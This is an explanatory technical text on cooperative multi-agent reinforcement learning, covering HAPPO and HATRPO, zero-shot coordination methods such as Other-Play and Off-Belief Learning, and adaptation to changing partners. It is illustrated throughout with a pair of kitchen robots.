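With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the penalty coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so each update could barely change a policy. Kuba and colleagues therefore offer two approximations. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence. HAPPO, the PPO version, uses clipping instead.

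One round of HAPPO goes as follows:

1. The team collects a batch with its current policies, and a central critic supplies the joint advantages, as in MAPPO.
2. The program draws a random order of agents.
3. The first agent updates its policy with the clipped objective.
4. For every recorded step, the program multiplies the advantage by the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action that agent took.
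5. The next agent updates its policy with these adjusted advantages, and the program repeats the adjustment until every agent has had its turn.

The earlier handover had an advantage of 1.95. If the pantry robot's update raises the probability of holding out a bowl from 0.2 to 0.24, the ratio is 1.2 and the stove robot learns from an advantage of 2.34. If the update lowers the probability to 0.1, the ratio is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.975. The stove robot thus gives more weight to moments that its partner's new policy makes more likely, without the team having to play again.

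The theorem requires conditions that a working team doesn't meet: the exact advantage of every joint action in every state, separate policies, and a minimum probability for every action. The policies in the proof also depend on the full state, while the kitchen robots see only part of it. HATRPO and HAPPO estimate advantages from samples and relax the penalty, so the return can fall in practice. Even the exact version guarantees only that the team won't get worse and will end near some equilibrium, which may be the one worth 7.

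### Evidence from simulated robots and StarCraft

Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and HAPPO mainly on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides a simulated robot's body among several agents. One agent might control a leg of a spider-like robot. Both methods beat MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG in all of these tasks, and the gap grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat MAPPO when MAPPO's agents had separate networks, so its lead didn't come only from avoiding a shared policy. On three StarCraft maps, all the methods compared won every game, so those results don't show which method is better.

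In a wider StarCraft comparison in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem*, MAPPO won more often than HAPPO on 12 of 15 maps. On 25m, where the team is 25 identical marines, MAPPO won 100% of games and HAPPO won 0.6%. MAPPO trained one shared network on data from all 25 marines, while HAPPO trained a separate network for each. The result is therefore better evidence about sharing data than about the order of updates, and sharing can matter more for a team of similar agents. HAPPO also updates its agents one after another, which slows training in large teams.

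### Problems with taking turns

HAPPO's fourth step multiplies the ratios together, so the advantages used to update an agent late in the order reflect every earlier agent's change. Le and Ta illustrate the problem with a game in which the team earns 1 if at least half the agents choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. In this game, the average ratio that reaches agent $m$, measured under the updated policies, is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, or about 328 for the seventeenth agent. In a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of HAPPO's advantages at times exceeded a million.

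Le and Ta's clip-HAPPO caps the combined ratio at 1. This keeps the variance from growing with the number of agents, but slightly biases the adjusted advantages. In MuJoCo tests with half the usual number of parallel simulations, and so less data per update, clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO in five of six tasks. This result is relevant to deployed teams, which usually have little data. Le and Ta also question the value of updating agents in a random order. Kuba and colleagues had found that a fixed order harmed HATRPO, especially with six agents, but Le and Ta saw little difference for HAPPO or clip-HAPPO in the two tasks they tried.

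Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, criticise HATRPO for giving every agent the same limit on how much its policy can change. In one of their games, the policies start near a low peak in the reward, and equal limits keep them there. Shek et al. instead set one limit for the whole team and give more of it to agents with more to gain. Their two versions improved final performance over HATRPO by 25.2% and 22.5%. This approach requires more coordination, because it has to compare the agents' expected gains before setting which agents may change and by how much.

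Agents can also account for one another's changes without taking turns. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced CoPPO, which adjusts each agent's advantage for changes in all its partners' policies and clips that adjustment to limit the variance. CoPPO outperformed the other methods in almost all of the six matrix games tested, including harder versions of the climbing game with four agents. In Le and Ta's tests, however, CoPPO with its recommended settings failed to converge on the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z.

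None of this work shows whether agents that act independently can reliably find the best joint policy, which Le and Ta describe as an open question for the whole family of methods.

### The cost of one shared policy

Sharing a network avoids the conflict, at least in the tray game, because the agents can't then move in different directions. If both robots have the same mean $\mu$, their expected reward is $\mu^2$, which is never negative.

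Kuba and colleagues give a game in which sharing does great harm. An even number of agents, $n$, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and otherwise earns nothing. With separate policies the agents can earn 1 every time. If they all share one policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

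$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

This probability is highest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Two robots that must split up between stove and pantry would succeed at best half the time, four agents one time in eight, and ten agents about one time in 500.

The result applies only to interchangeable agents, with no ID numbers or different histories to tell them apart. So it doesn't contradict the StarCraft results in which shared networks did better, but it does show that sharing a network can reduce performance when nothing distinguishes the agents.

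Sharing weights also interferes with updating agents in turn. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, consider teams in which only similar agents share weights. When the first agent in a group updates, the other agents' policies change before their turns. The ratios for later agents then start from the wrong policies, and the correction that should keep the updates consistent becomes unreliable.

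### Coordinating updates without a central critic

The two kitchen robots could avoid the tray problem by learning on different days. The robot that is learning then has a partner with fixed weights and needs only a local critic. The robots have to coordinate their turns and collect fresh data after each update. Collecting a batch of 3,200 steps takes 53 minutes, so a round takes under two hours for two robots and would take about a day for a team of 27.

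HAPPO's ratios save that time by letting every agent learn from the same batch. A robot that has finished its update would have to send its partner one number for each recorded step, 3,200 in this case, but would not have to send its weights or observations. The ratios come only from the robots' own policies, though HAPPO takes its advantages from a central critic.

Agents that learn simultaneously need even less communication if their policy updates are small enough. Le and Ta cite proofs that independent policy-gradient learners approach a Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes fully cooperative ones. The agents still have to follow compatible learning rules, and small updates require more data. Algorithms designed for decentralised learning after deployment relax some of these requirements.

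All of these arrangements can leave the team at 7 in the climbing game. Reaching 11 takes a joint trial, in which both robots switch to the new way of passing the pot at an agreed time and keep to it long enough to measure the result. Two robots with three actions each have only nine combinations to try, but a larger team has too many to try them all, so someone first has to suggest one worth trying.

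## Why trained teams fail with unfamiliar partners, and how training can reduce it

Unlike the climbing game, which has a single best joint action, many tasks have several equally good joint policies. An agent from a team that found one of them may fail with an agent from a team that found another. Suppose a manufacturer trains two pairs of kitchen robots from different random seeds. The pantry robot leaves clean bowls on the left counter in the first pair and on the right counter in the second. Both pairs serve soup equally fast. If an owner combines the stove robot from one pair with the pantry robot from the other, the stove robot reaches for bowls on an empty counter.

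A convention is an arbitrary but shared way of coordinating, such as which counter to use. Joint training readily creates conventions because the algorithm rewards whatever works with the current partner, and both agents keep changing until their habits match. A centralised critic doesn't discourage this, since it also learns only from games between the agents in training. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with an unseen partner without further training.

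### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1.0 every time. Nothing in the rules distinguishes these nine levers, so another training run is just as likely to settle on any other. Two agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine, and their expected reward is

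$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.0 \approx 0.11$$

Two players who have never met can earn 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, which is the safe choice because it is the only one with a different payoff. Ordinary joint training never produces this choice, because partners who can agree in advance earn 1 by pulling any of the others. An agent that pulls the tenth lever earns 0.1 less with its own partner, but on average almost 0.8 more with strangers.

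Two scores measure the difference. Self-play is the return of a team whose agents trained together, and cross-play is the return of agents from separate training runs put together. For two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in a two-player game, the cross-play score averages over who takes which role:

$$XP(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2) + J(\pi'_1, \pi_2)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and the subscripts mark the two roles. Researchers usually train agents in several runs, try every pairing, and compare the average return of partners from the same run with that of partners from different runs. A large gap means that the agents depend on conventions, but a small gap is not enough to show that they work well with unfamiliar partners, since agents that learn nothing useful have no gap either.

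### The early evidence from Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play two-player Hanabi, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. They trained them with SAD, the strongest learning method for the game at the time. Agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Many of the mixed pairs differed in network design as well as seed, which may have widened the gap.

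The agents had learned different meanings for the same hint. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took that hint to mean "play your second card". Either meaning works if both players share it, but a wrong guess can lose the team one of its three lives.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Paired with one of the best self-play bots of the time, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. This average includes points scored before the last life was lost, although the usual rules give such games zero points. The same bot scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed.

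### MAPPO with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Later training methods have nearly closed the gap in Hanabi, but a standard MAPPO team can still fail badly with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained MAPPO in 12 separate runs in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen. An agent averaged 18.49 points with its own training partner and 2.99 with ten partners it had not trained with. Four of the ten had learned by reinforcement learning, four imitated recorded play, and two followed hand-written rules.

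Before any training, with random starting weights, the same agents averaged about 12.8 points with these ten partners, more than they scored after training. The drop was largest with the two rule-following partners, from about 63 points to 11. Those partners can evidently make soup without much help, as long as the other agent doesn't block them.

Across the ten new partners, the MAPPO agent and its partner blocked or bumped into each other in 28% of time steps, 18 percentage points more than before training. Luo and Li attribute this to the trained agent sticking to routes that its old partner had learned to leave free, which a new partner doesn't know to do.

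Luo and Li contrast MAPPO with Disco103, an update rule that researchers discovered by machine learning instead of designing by hand. Disco103 agents averaged 9.96 points with the ten unfamiliar partners, and the pairs got in each other's way in 13% of steps. Luo and Li credit the update rule with keeping behaviour flexible. But Disco103 agents earned only 2.81 points with their own partners, and they too did worse with the unfamiliar partners than before training. Agents that have learned little also rarely get in their partners' way, so this is weak evidence that Disco103 makes better teammates.

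The MAPPO teams were also far from fully trained. They trained for 262,160 steps, compared with ten million in MAPPO's StarCraft tests, and delivered at least one soup in only 47% of episodes. Longer training might increase or decrease the drop.

### Separating an agent's gain from its partner's

A rising team score doesn't reveal which agent improved. Luo and Li save both policies before and after training and then test all four combinations. In $J_{10}$, for example, the first index means that the agent is trained and the second that its partner is not. The team's total gain splits into three parts:

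$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})$$

The first part of the pair's improvement is the agent's own gain, measured with its untrained partner. The second is the partner's gain, measured with the untrained agent. The rest comes from how well the two trained policies fit together.

Suppose the two kitchen robots together earn 10 points before training and 40 after. The trained stove robot and the untrained pantry robot earn 8, while the untrained stove robot and the trained pantry robot earn 14. Using only the trained stove robot therefore lowers the original score by 2, and using only the trained pantry robot raises it by 4. The remaining 28 points of the 30-point gain come from how well the two trained robots' behaviours fit together.

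Luo and Li found a real case of this in a navigation task where each agent has to reach its own goal. After a short training run, a Disco103 team had gained 1.066 points, but the agent had improved only when paired with its training partner. The agent's own gain was −0.119, so the partner's gain and the fit together contributed 1.185.

The fit term can include skills that would be useful with any competent partner. For example, a stove robot that has learned to ladle soup gains nothing from that skill if its partner never holds out a bowl, so the skill is counted as fit. Testing with held-out partners, which took no part in the training, helps distinguish these general skills from those that work only with the training partners. In a task where agents fly in formation and shelter each other from the wind, MAPPO teams gained 1.464 points together, but a MAPPO agent gained only 0.254 with held-out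 partners.

Trained teams also do not always fail with unfamiliar partners. After about a million training steps on a navigation task, MAPPO agents completed the task in 94.5% of episodes with their own partners and 95.0% with partners they had not trained with. When each agent has its own assigned goal, the agents have little to agree on, so an unfamiliar partner has few chances to make a mistake.

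### Other-Play: relabelling the game at random

The main remedies all change the objective, settings or partners used in training. The weights then stay fixed after deployment, as they do for an ordinary MAPPO team.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes away the benefit of arbitrary choices. A symmetry of a task is a way of renaming its states, observations and actions that leaves the dynamics and rewards as they were. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, and so is any rearrangement of Hanabi's five colours, which gives 120 in all. Where self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, Other-Play maximises

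$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy with its labels changed. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. One player's red may then be the other's blue, so a private meaning for red stops working.

In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the first nine levers, and the pair earns 0.11 on average. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9. Agents trained on the new objective with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore learn to pull the tenth lever.

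In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed its self-play score. Training agents to predict whether their own cards are playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. This Hanabi-specific aid therefore contributed at least as much to the best result as Other-Play's relabelling did. The board game players also did better with a bot trained in both ways than with the self-play bot, averaging 15.75 points and losing all their lives in 45% of games. On the same decks, this bot outscored the self-play bot in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. That is a clear difference for such a small test, although the test compared only one selected bot from each method.

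Other-Play requires the designer to know and supply the task's symmetries. This is easy for a card game but harder for a real kitchen, whose two sides are seldom exact mirror images. If the left-hand counter is one step closer to the stove, swapping the counters is no longer a symmetry, and Other-Play does not prevent the agents from learning a convention about where to put the bowls.

Other-Play also permits conventions that treat all labels alike. The worst partner among the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours doesn't change that rule, but an unfamiliar partner has no reason to guess it.

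### Off-Belief Learning: reading nothing into past actions

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses such private meanings. When a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the card is certainly green, because that information is grounded in the rules of the game. In a team that hints only at playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable, but only to someone who knows this convention.

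An agent trained by Off-Belief Learning acts as though everyone had followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ up to now and will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on:

$$\pi_1(a \mid h_i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h_i)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid h_i)/T\big)}$$

The value $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ is the expected return under that assumption, and the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. At the first level, $\pi_0$ acts at random, so its choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions and the agent learns only from the facts in the hint. The agent can still expect its partner to use those facts sensibly later, which an agent trained simply to play well with a random partner could not.

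A small guessing game shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play pairs use the lamp as a code for one of the animals and earn 10. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, about half of the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10. Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob learns nothing from the lamp, so Alice removes the barrier and the pair earns 5, whichever training runs they come from.

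Hu and colleagues prove that each choice of $\pi_0$ and $T$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$, so in principle independent runs can't end up with different conventions. Developers can then repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$. At this second level, an agent assumes its partner's past actions followed $\pi_1$ and reads some meaning into them, so conventions return, but they are the same in every run.

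The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The bot in the last column learned to imitate human players from recorded online games.

| Method | Own partner | Same method, separate run | Human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

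Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions, which suggests that much of good Hanabi play doesn't need them. The higher levels recover the remaining points and also score better with the imitating bot.

The proof of uniqueness requires agents to act in turn. In a one-step game where two players must simultaneously choose the same lever, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Designers can impose an order on simultaneous moves, but the order can change the resulting policy, so everyone has to use the same order. The method also needs a model that guesses the hidden state from an agent's history, and a simulator that can continue play from that guess. Both are available for Hanabi, but using the method in a working kitchen would require a good simulation of everything the agent can't see.

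### Strong entropy regularisation

A much simpler remedy is to increase $\sigma$, the coefficient in MAPPO's objective that rewards random actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that raising it can stop separate runs from settling on different conventions. They demonstrate this with a one-step game:

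| A ↓ / B → | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **a2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **a3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With little entropy regularisation, a training run settles on either a1 and b1 or a2 and b2, each with a reward of 2. Agents from runs that settled on different pairs get −2 when they play together. The third action gives 1 with any partner. A convention starts when one agent happens to lean slightly towards its first action. This makes the first action better for its partner too, so the partner leans the same way, which strengthens the original bias. Entropy regularisation rewards randomness, which pushes both agents back towards even odds. If $\sigma$ is high enough, this push is always stronger than the bias, and neither of the first two actions can gain an advantage over the other.

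Where training comes to rest, each agent's probabilities satisfy

$$\pi_i(a \mid h_i) \propto \exp\big(Q_i(a \mid h_i)/\sigma\big)$$

with $Q_i$ as the expected return of an action given how the partner currently plays. For $\sigma = 1.2$, solving this for the game above gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Such a pair averages only 0.69 points, since it still acts at random much of the time. After training, however, the developer can make each agent always take its most probable action. Both then choose their third action, and they earn 1 with each other and with agents from any other run. In this game, Forkel and colleagues found that the threshold for $\sigma$ lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

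They prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the task's symmetries without anyone having to list them. The proof covers policies stored as tables and learning that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy updates of ordinary size, but they found an error in that part and now offer it as a conjecture. The evidence for neural networks is experimental.

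The Hanabi experiments used IPPO with a recurrent network and four or five runs per setting. The higher value of $\sigma$ was 0.05, except with five players, where it was 0.08. All scores are for agents that take their most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, σ = 0.01 | Cross-play, σ = 0.01 | Self-play, higher σ | Cross-play, higher σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
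| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, changing one setting raised the cross-play score by nine points and lowered the self-play score by 0.03. The new cross-play score was also higher than 24.30, the previous best from the more elaborate methods. A two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, while the six levels of Off-Belief Learning that Forkel and colleagues trained for comparison took more than 240. In Overcooked, cross-play sometimes kept improving up to $\sigma = 0.5$, while the earlier studies that Forkel and colleagues cite used values no higher than 0.1.

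Given these numbers, some of the older failures that looked like an inherent weakness of policy-gradient training came from a low $\sigma$. Developers had chosen that setting by looking only at self-play, where it does slightly better.

The method works only if a good policy without arbitrary conventions remains attractive while everyone is acting partly at random. This can fail in the guessing game. Suppose removing the barrier deducts 3 points, and Bob then guesses correctly with probability $q$. The pair's expected score is $20q - 13$, which exceeds the 1 point for ending the game if $q$ is above 0.70. If removing the barrier deducts 8 points, $q$ must be above 0.95. Removing it is still the best policy that works with strangers, but the randomness that prevents a lamp code also makes Bob too unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game. The same seems to happen in Yokai, a newer cooperative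 game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once $\sigma$ was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Networks with memory needed a much lower $\sigma$ for separate runs to become compatible than networks that saw only the latest observation. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to fit its whole message into one action, which requires a very specialised code. MAPPO's memoryless actors may have the same problem, though this experiment didn't include them.

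### Whether other random seeds are a good enough test

Most of these scores come from pairing agents that differ only in their random seed, but two companies that implement the same method would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether such differences make agents coordinate less well. They used IPPO to train 22 versions of Other-Play agents for Yokai, with eight seeds each. The versions varied in details such as the network's memory type and depth, the learning-rate schedule, the discount factor and how the weights were initialised. Half of the versions played too poorly to be informative, which left 11.

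Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. For this method and game, different seeds could adequately stand in for different implementations. Wolski and colleagues note that the answer could differ for other games or for Off-Belief Learning. One team wrote all 22 versions, so the experiment couldn't capture disagreements about what the method's description means.

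Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that cross-play within one algorithm is not a rigorous test, because an agent may carry over implicit knowledge of partners built the same way. The Hanabi results support this. Other-Play agents scored 21.77 points with each other but 8.55 with the human-imitating bot, and the self-play bot that scored 20.99 across seeds scored 9.15 with people. Part of such a drop reflects the new partner's limits, since the imitating bot averaged only 17.46 with copies of itself in three-player games. But those limits don't explain the differences between the methods in the table, which scored from 0.83 to 16.76 with the same bot.

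The August result and the objection concern different kinds of unfamiliar partner. Pairing agents trained from different random seeds is an easy way to check whether a method reaches the same conventions in each run, but it can't show whether a person would follow those conventions.

### Training with a population of partners

If the future partner won't come from the same algorithm, a designer can try to collect many kinds of partner in advance. The agent $\pi_c$ then learns to do well on average over a population $\mathcal{P}$:

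$$J(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi_c, \pi_p)\big]$$

Fictitious Co-Play (2021) builds its population of training partners from self-play agents with different seeds, which gives them different conventions, and adds copies saved early and midway through their training to vary the level of skill. The partners then stay fixed while the final agent learns to work with all of them. COLE (2023) instead extends its population step by step, training each new policy with an emphasis on the existing policies it cooperates with badly.

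All such methods assume that the population resembles the partners the agents will meet later. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested this assumption in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. The goals can be assigned in $4! = 24$ equally good ways. They averaged the scores over ten seeds.

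| Method | Own partners | Separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982.0 | 957.2 |

Fictitious Co-Play tripled IPPO's cross-play score, but its score still dropped by three-quarters with unfamiliar partners. Training with different random seeds doesn't guarantee different conventions, and a modest population can easily miss many of the 24 assignments.

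State-Blocked Coordination, Kang and colleagues' own method, produces variety on purpose. During training, it subtracts a penalty from the partners' reward when they enter certain randomly chosen states:

$$\tilde{R}(s, \mathbf{a}, s') = R(s, \mathbf{a}, s') - \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[s' \in \tilde{S}]$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the set of blocked states, $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty, and the last factor is 1 if the new state is in the set and 0 otherwise. In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the agents approach a blocked state. Partners that have to avoid the area around one goal divide the goals differently. The final agent receives the ordinary reward and isn't told which states are blocked, so it must adapt to its partner's behaviour. The approach assumes that blocking states produces the kinds of behaviour that real strangers show. A goal-sharing game suits this assumption unusually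 well, and Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings for each environment.

Larger populations help too, but training every partner separately takes a lot of computation. Hui and colleagues put the whole population into one network, where the partners share most of the weights and each has its own small output module. An extra training term rewards the modules for choosing different actions in the same situation. In a one-step game with a 50-by-50 payoff table, every method had poor cross-play with a population of two, but this method's cross-play improved markedly as the population grew.

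### New partners in new kitchens

A fixed training kitchen limits an agent as well, because it may learn one sequence of moves that suits that kitchen alone. A 2025 method called cross-environment cooperation trains self-play agents on a large number of generated layouts. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined this with a partner population in November 2026. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), maximises

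$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\big[J_m(\pi_c, \pi_p)\big]$$

where $J_m$ is the expected return in environment $m$. The average runs over generated environments and over partners $\pi_p$ from a population that also trained across them. The population consisted of six self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training. The researchers behind the 2025 method had also tried to combine both kinds of variety, but their agents performed poorly with standard networks. CECP adds a second task, in which the final agent must predict the next state of the game. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move, and cross-play fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the task.

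In a simple foraging game where two agents have to meet at the same goal, training on varied environments alone earned about half the reward of CECP when both the partner and the goal positions were new, so varying the environments had not prevented conventions from forming. In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score on five standard layouts it had not trained on, ahead of methods trained separately on each layout.

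Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, who each played one short game with each of six agents. CECP earned the highest average return on both layouts tested, and participants rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating agent. This is stronger evidence about human partners than the 20-person Hanabi test, though it covers only two layouts of a game in which both players see the whole kitchen.

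The method needs a generator that can produce realistic variations of the task, and a lot of computing. Each agent trained for three billion steps, 300 times as many as MAPPO used on StarCraft. Zhang and colleagues say that the variety of partners and environments in training limits performance. A cook whose habits lie outside that range is still unfamiliar to the finished policy, and working with the cook every day does not train the policy on those habits.

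Within an episode, however, the CECP agent does respond to its partner, even though its weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the internal state of its recurrent network whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy rose as the episode went on. In one situation, the agent held an onion while the nearest pot had one onion in it and another pot had two. It usually chose the nearest pot with a well-trained partner, which would probably add the next onion, but with a poorly trained one it tended to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself.

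## How a policy with fixed weights can adapt to a changing partner

The CECP agent chose its pot differently for different partners, although its weights never changed. A policy can adapt like this if it has a memory and training has rewarded it for using that memory to track its partner. How well it adapts depends on how the partner changes.

### Four ways a partner can change

Suppose a human cook takes over the pantry, and the stove robot has to predict which counter the next clean bowl will be on.

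- A *different but steady* partner has its own convention and keeps to it. The new cook always uses the right-hand counter.
- A *switching* partner jumps between conventions. The cook uses the left-hand counter for a while, then the right.
- A *drifting* partner changes gradually. The cook puts the bowls 1 cm further along the counter each day.
- A *learning* partner changes in response to the agent. The cook notices where the robot reaches and starts leaving bowls there.

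*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies methods partly by whether they assume other agents change smoothly or abruptly. It also ranks five ways of handling these changes, from simplest to most sophisticated: ignoring the change, forgetting old experience, responding to a set of known partner models, learning new models, and reasoning about how the partner reasons.

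An agent can often keep up with a drifting partner by forgetting old observations. If the spot a robot must reach for moves 1 cm a day in the same direction, a robot that reaches for yesterday's spot is always 1 cm off, while one that reaches for the original spot is 30 cm off after a month. Relying on the latest observation can fail when the partner also learns. If the robot copies the cook's last choice while the cook copies the robot's, and they start on opposite sides, they swap sides every round and never meet. Meinert and colleagues call this kind of change endogenous, because it may be a response to the agent itself.

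### A partner who switches

Suppose the cook uses one of two counters and switches with probability $p = 0.02$ after each round, or once every 50 rounds on average. A robot that always reaches to the left, and starts on the same side as the cook, matches the cook after $t$ rounds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (1 - 2p)^t\big)$$

This is 83% after 10 rounds and 56% after 50, and it approaches 50% in the long run. A robot that reaches wherever the last bowl was fails only when the cook has just switched, so it matches 98% of the time. Neither robot changes its weights, and the second only has to remember the cook's last choice.

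Copying works less well if the cook makes mistakes. Suppose the cook puts one bowl in ten on the wrong counter. The copying robot follows each mistake and matches only 81% of the time. A robot that changes sides only after two contrary choices in a row matches 85%. Even a robot that was told which convention the cook had followed in the previous round would match only 88%. The best rule therefore depends on how often the partner switches and how often it makes mistakes. Training can teach a policy that rule if the training partners behave like the partners it meets after deployment.

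### Training a memory to track partners

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy that adapts while its weights stay fixed. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a partner from a varied collection without identifying it to the agent. The agent's memory starts empty, so its first actions have to suit many possible partners. Its observations of the partner then update the memory, which affects its later actions. The learning algorithm optimises the return over the whole episode, so it favours weights that turn early observations of the partner into better choices later on.

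In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation to very simple partners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each training partner had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After training with such partners, an agent quickly found the best response to a given partner within a 100-round game, with no change to its weights.

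### Inferring the type of partner

A recurrent network has to discover for itself what is worth remembering. Bayesian inference instead gives the memory a definite form: a probability for each type of partner. If $b_t(k)$ is the probability of type $k$ before the partner acts, and $\pi_k(a \mid h)$ is the chance that this type would take action $a$ after history $h$, the new probability is

$$b_{t+1}(k) = \frac{b_t(k)\,\pi_k(a \mid h)}{\sum_j b_t(j)\,\pi_j(a \mid h)}$$

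If the partner may switch types, the agent then moves a little probability from each type to the others. In the example of the absent-minded cook, after a long run of bowls on the left, the robot gives the left-hand convention a probability of 0.98 for the next round. One bowl on the right lowers this to 0.82, so the robot still reaches left. A second lowers it to 0.34, and the robot reaches right.

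In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) trained networks to approximate this kind of inference when nobody can list the types in advance. Their method, MeLIBA, describes each partner by a permanent "character" and a "mental state" that can change at every step. One network estimates both from the history of play, and it learns to do so by predicting the partner's future actions. The policy then receives the estimates and their uncertainty.

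The uncertainty matters because it can be worth taking an action just to find out more. A robot that can't tell which counter the cook prefers might wait a moment to see where the first bowl lands, and lose less than it would by repeatedly guessing wrong. In principle, the best policy balances such a delay exactly against its later benefit, but it can feasibly be calculated only for very small tasks. In Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, MeLIBA did better than both a recurrent policy without an explicit estimate of the partner and methods that acted on one sampled guess about the partner and so couldn't account for uncertainty.

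### Ad hoc teamwork

Adapting to unfamiliar teammates has long been the main problem in research on *ad hoc teamwork*. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. A common approach gives the agent a library of teammate types, defined by an expert or learned from data. The agent works out which type it has met and responds accordingly.

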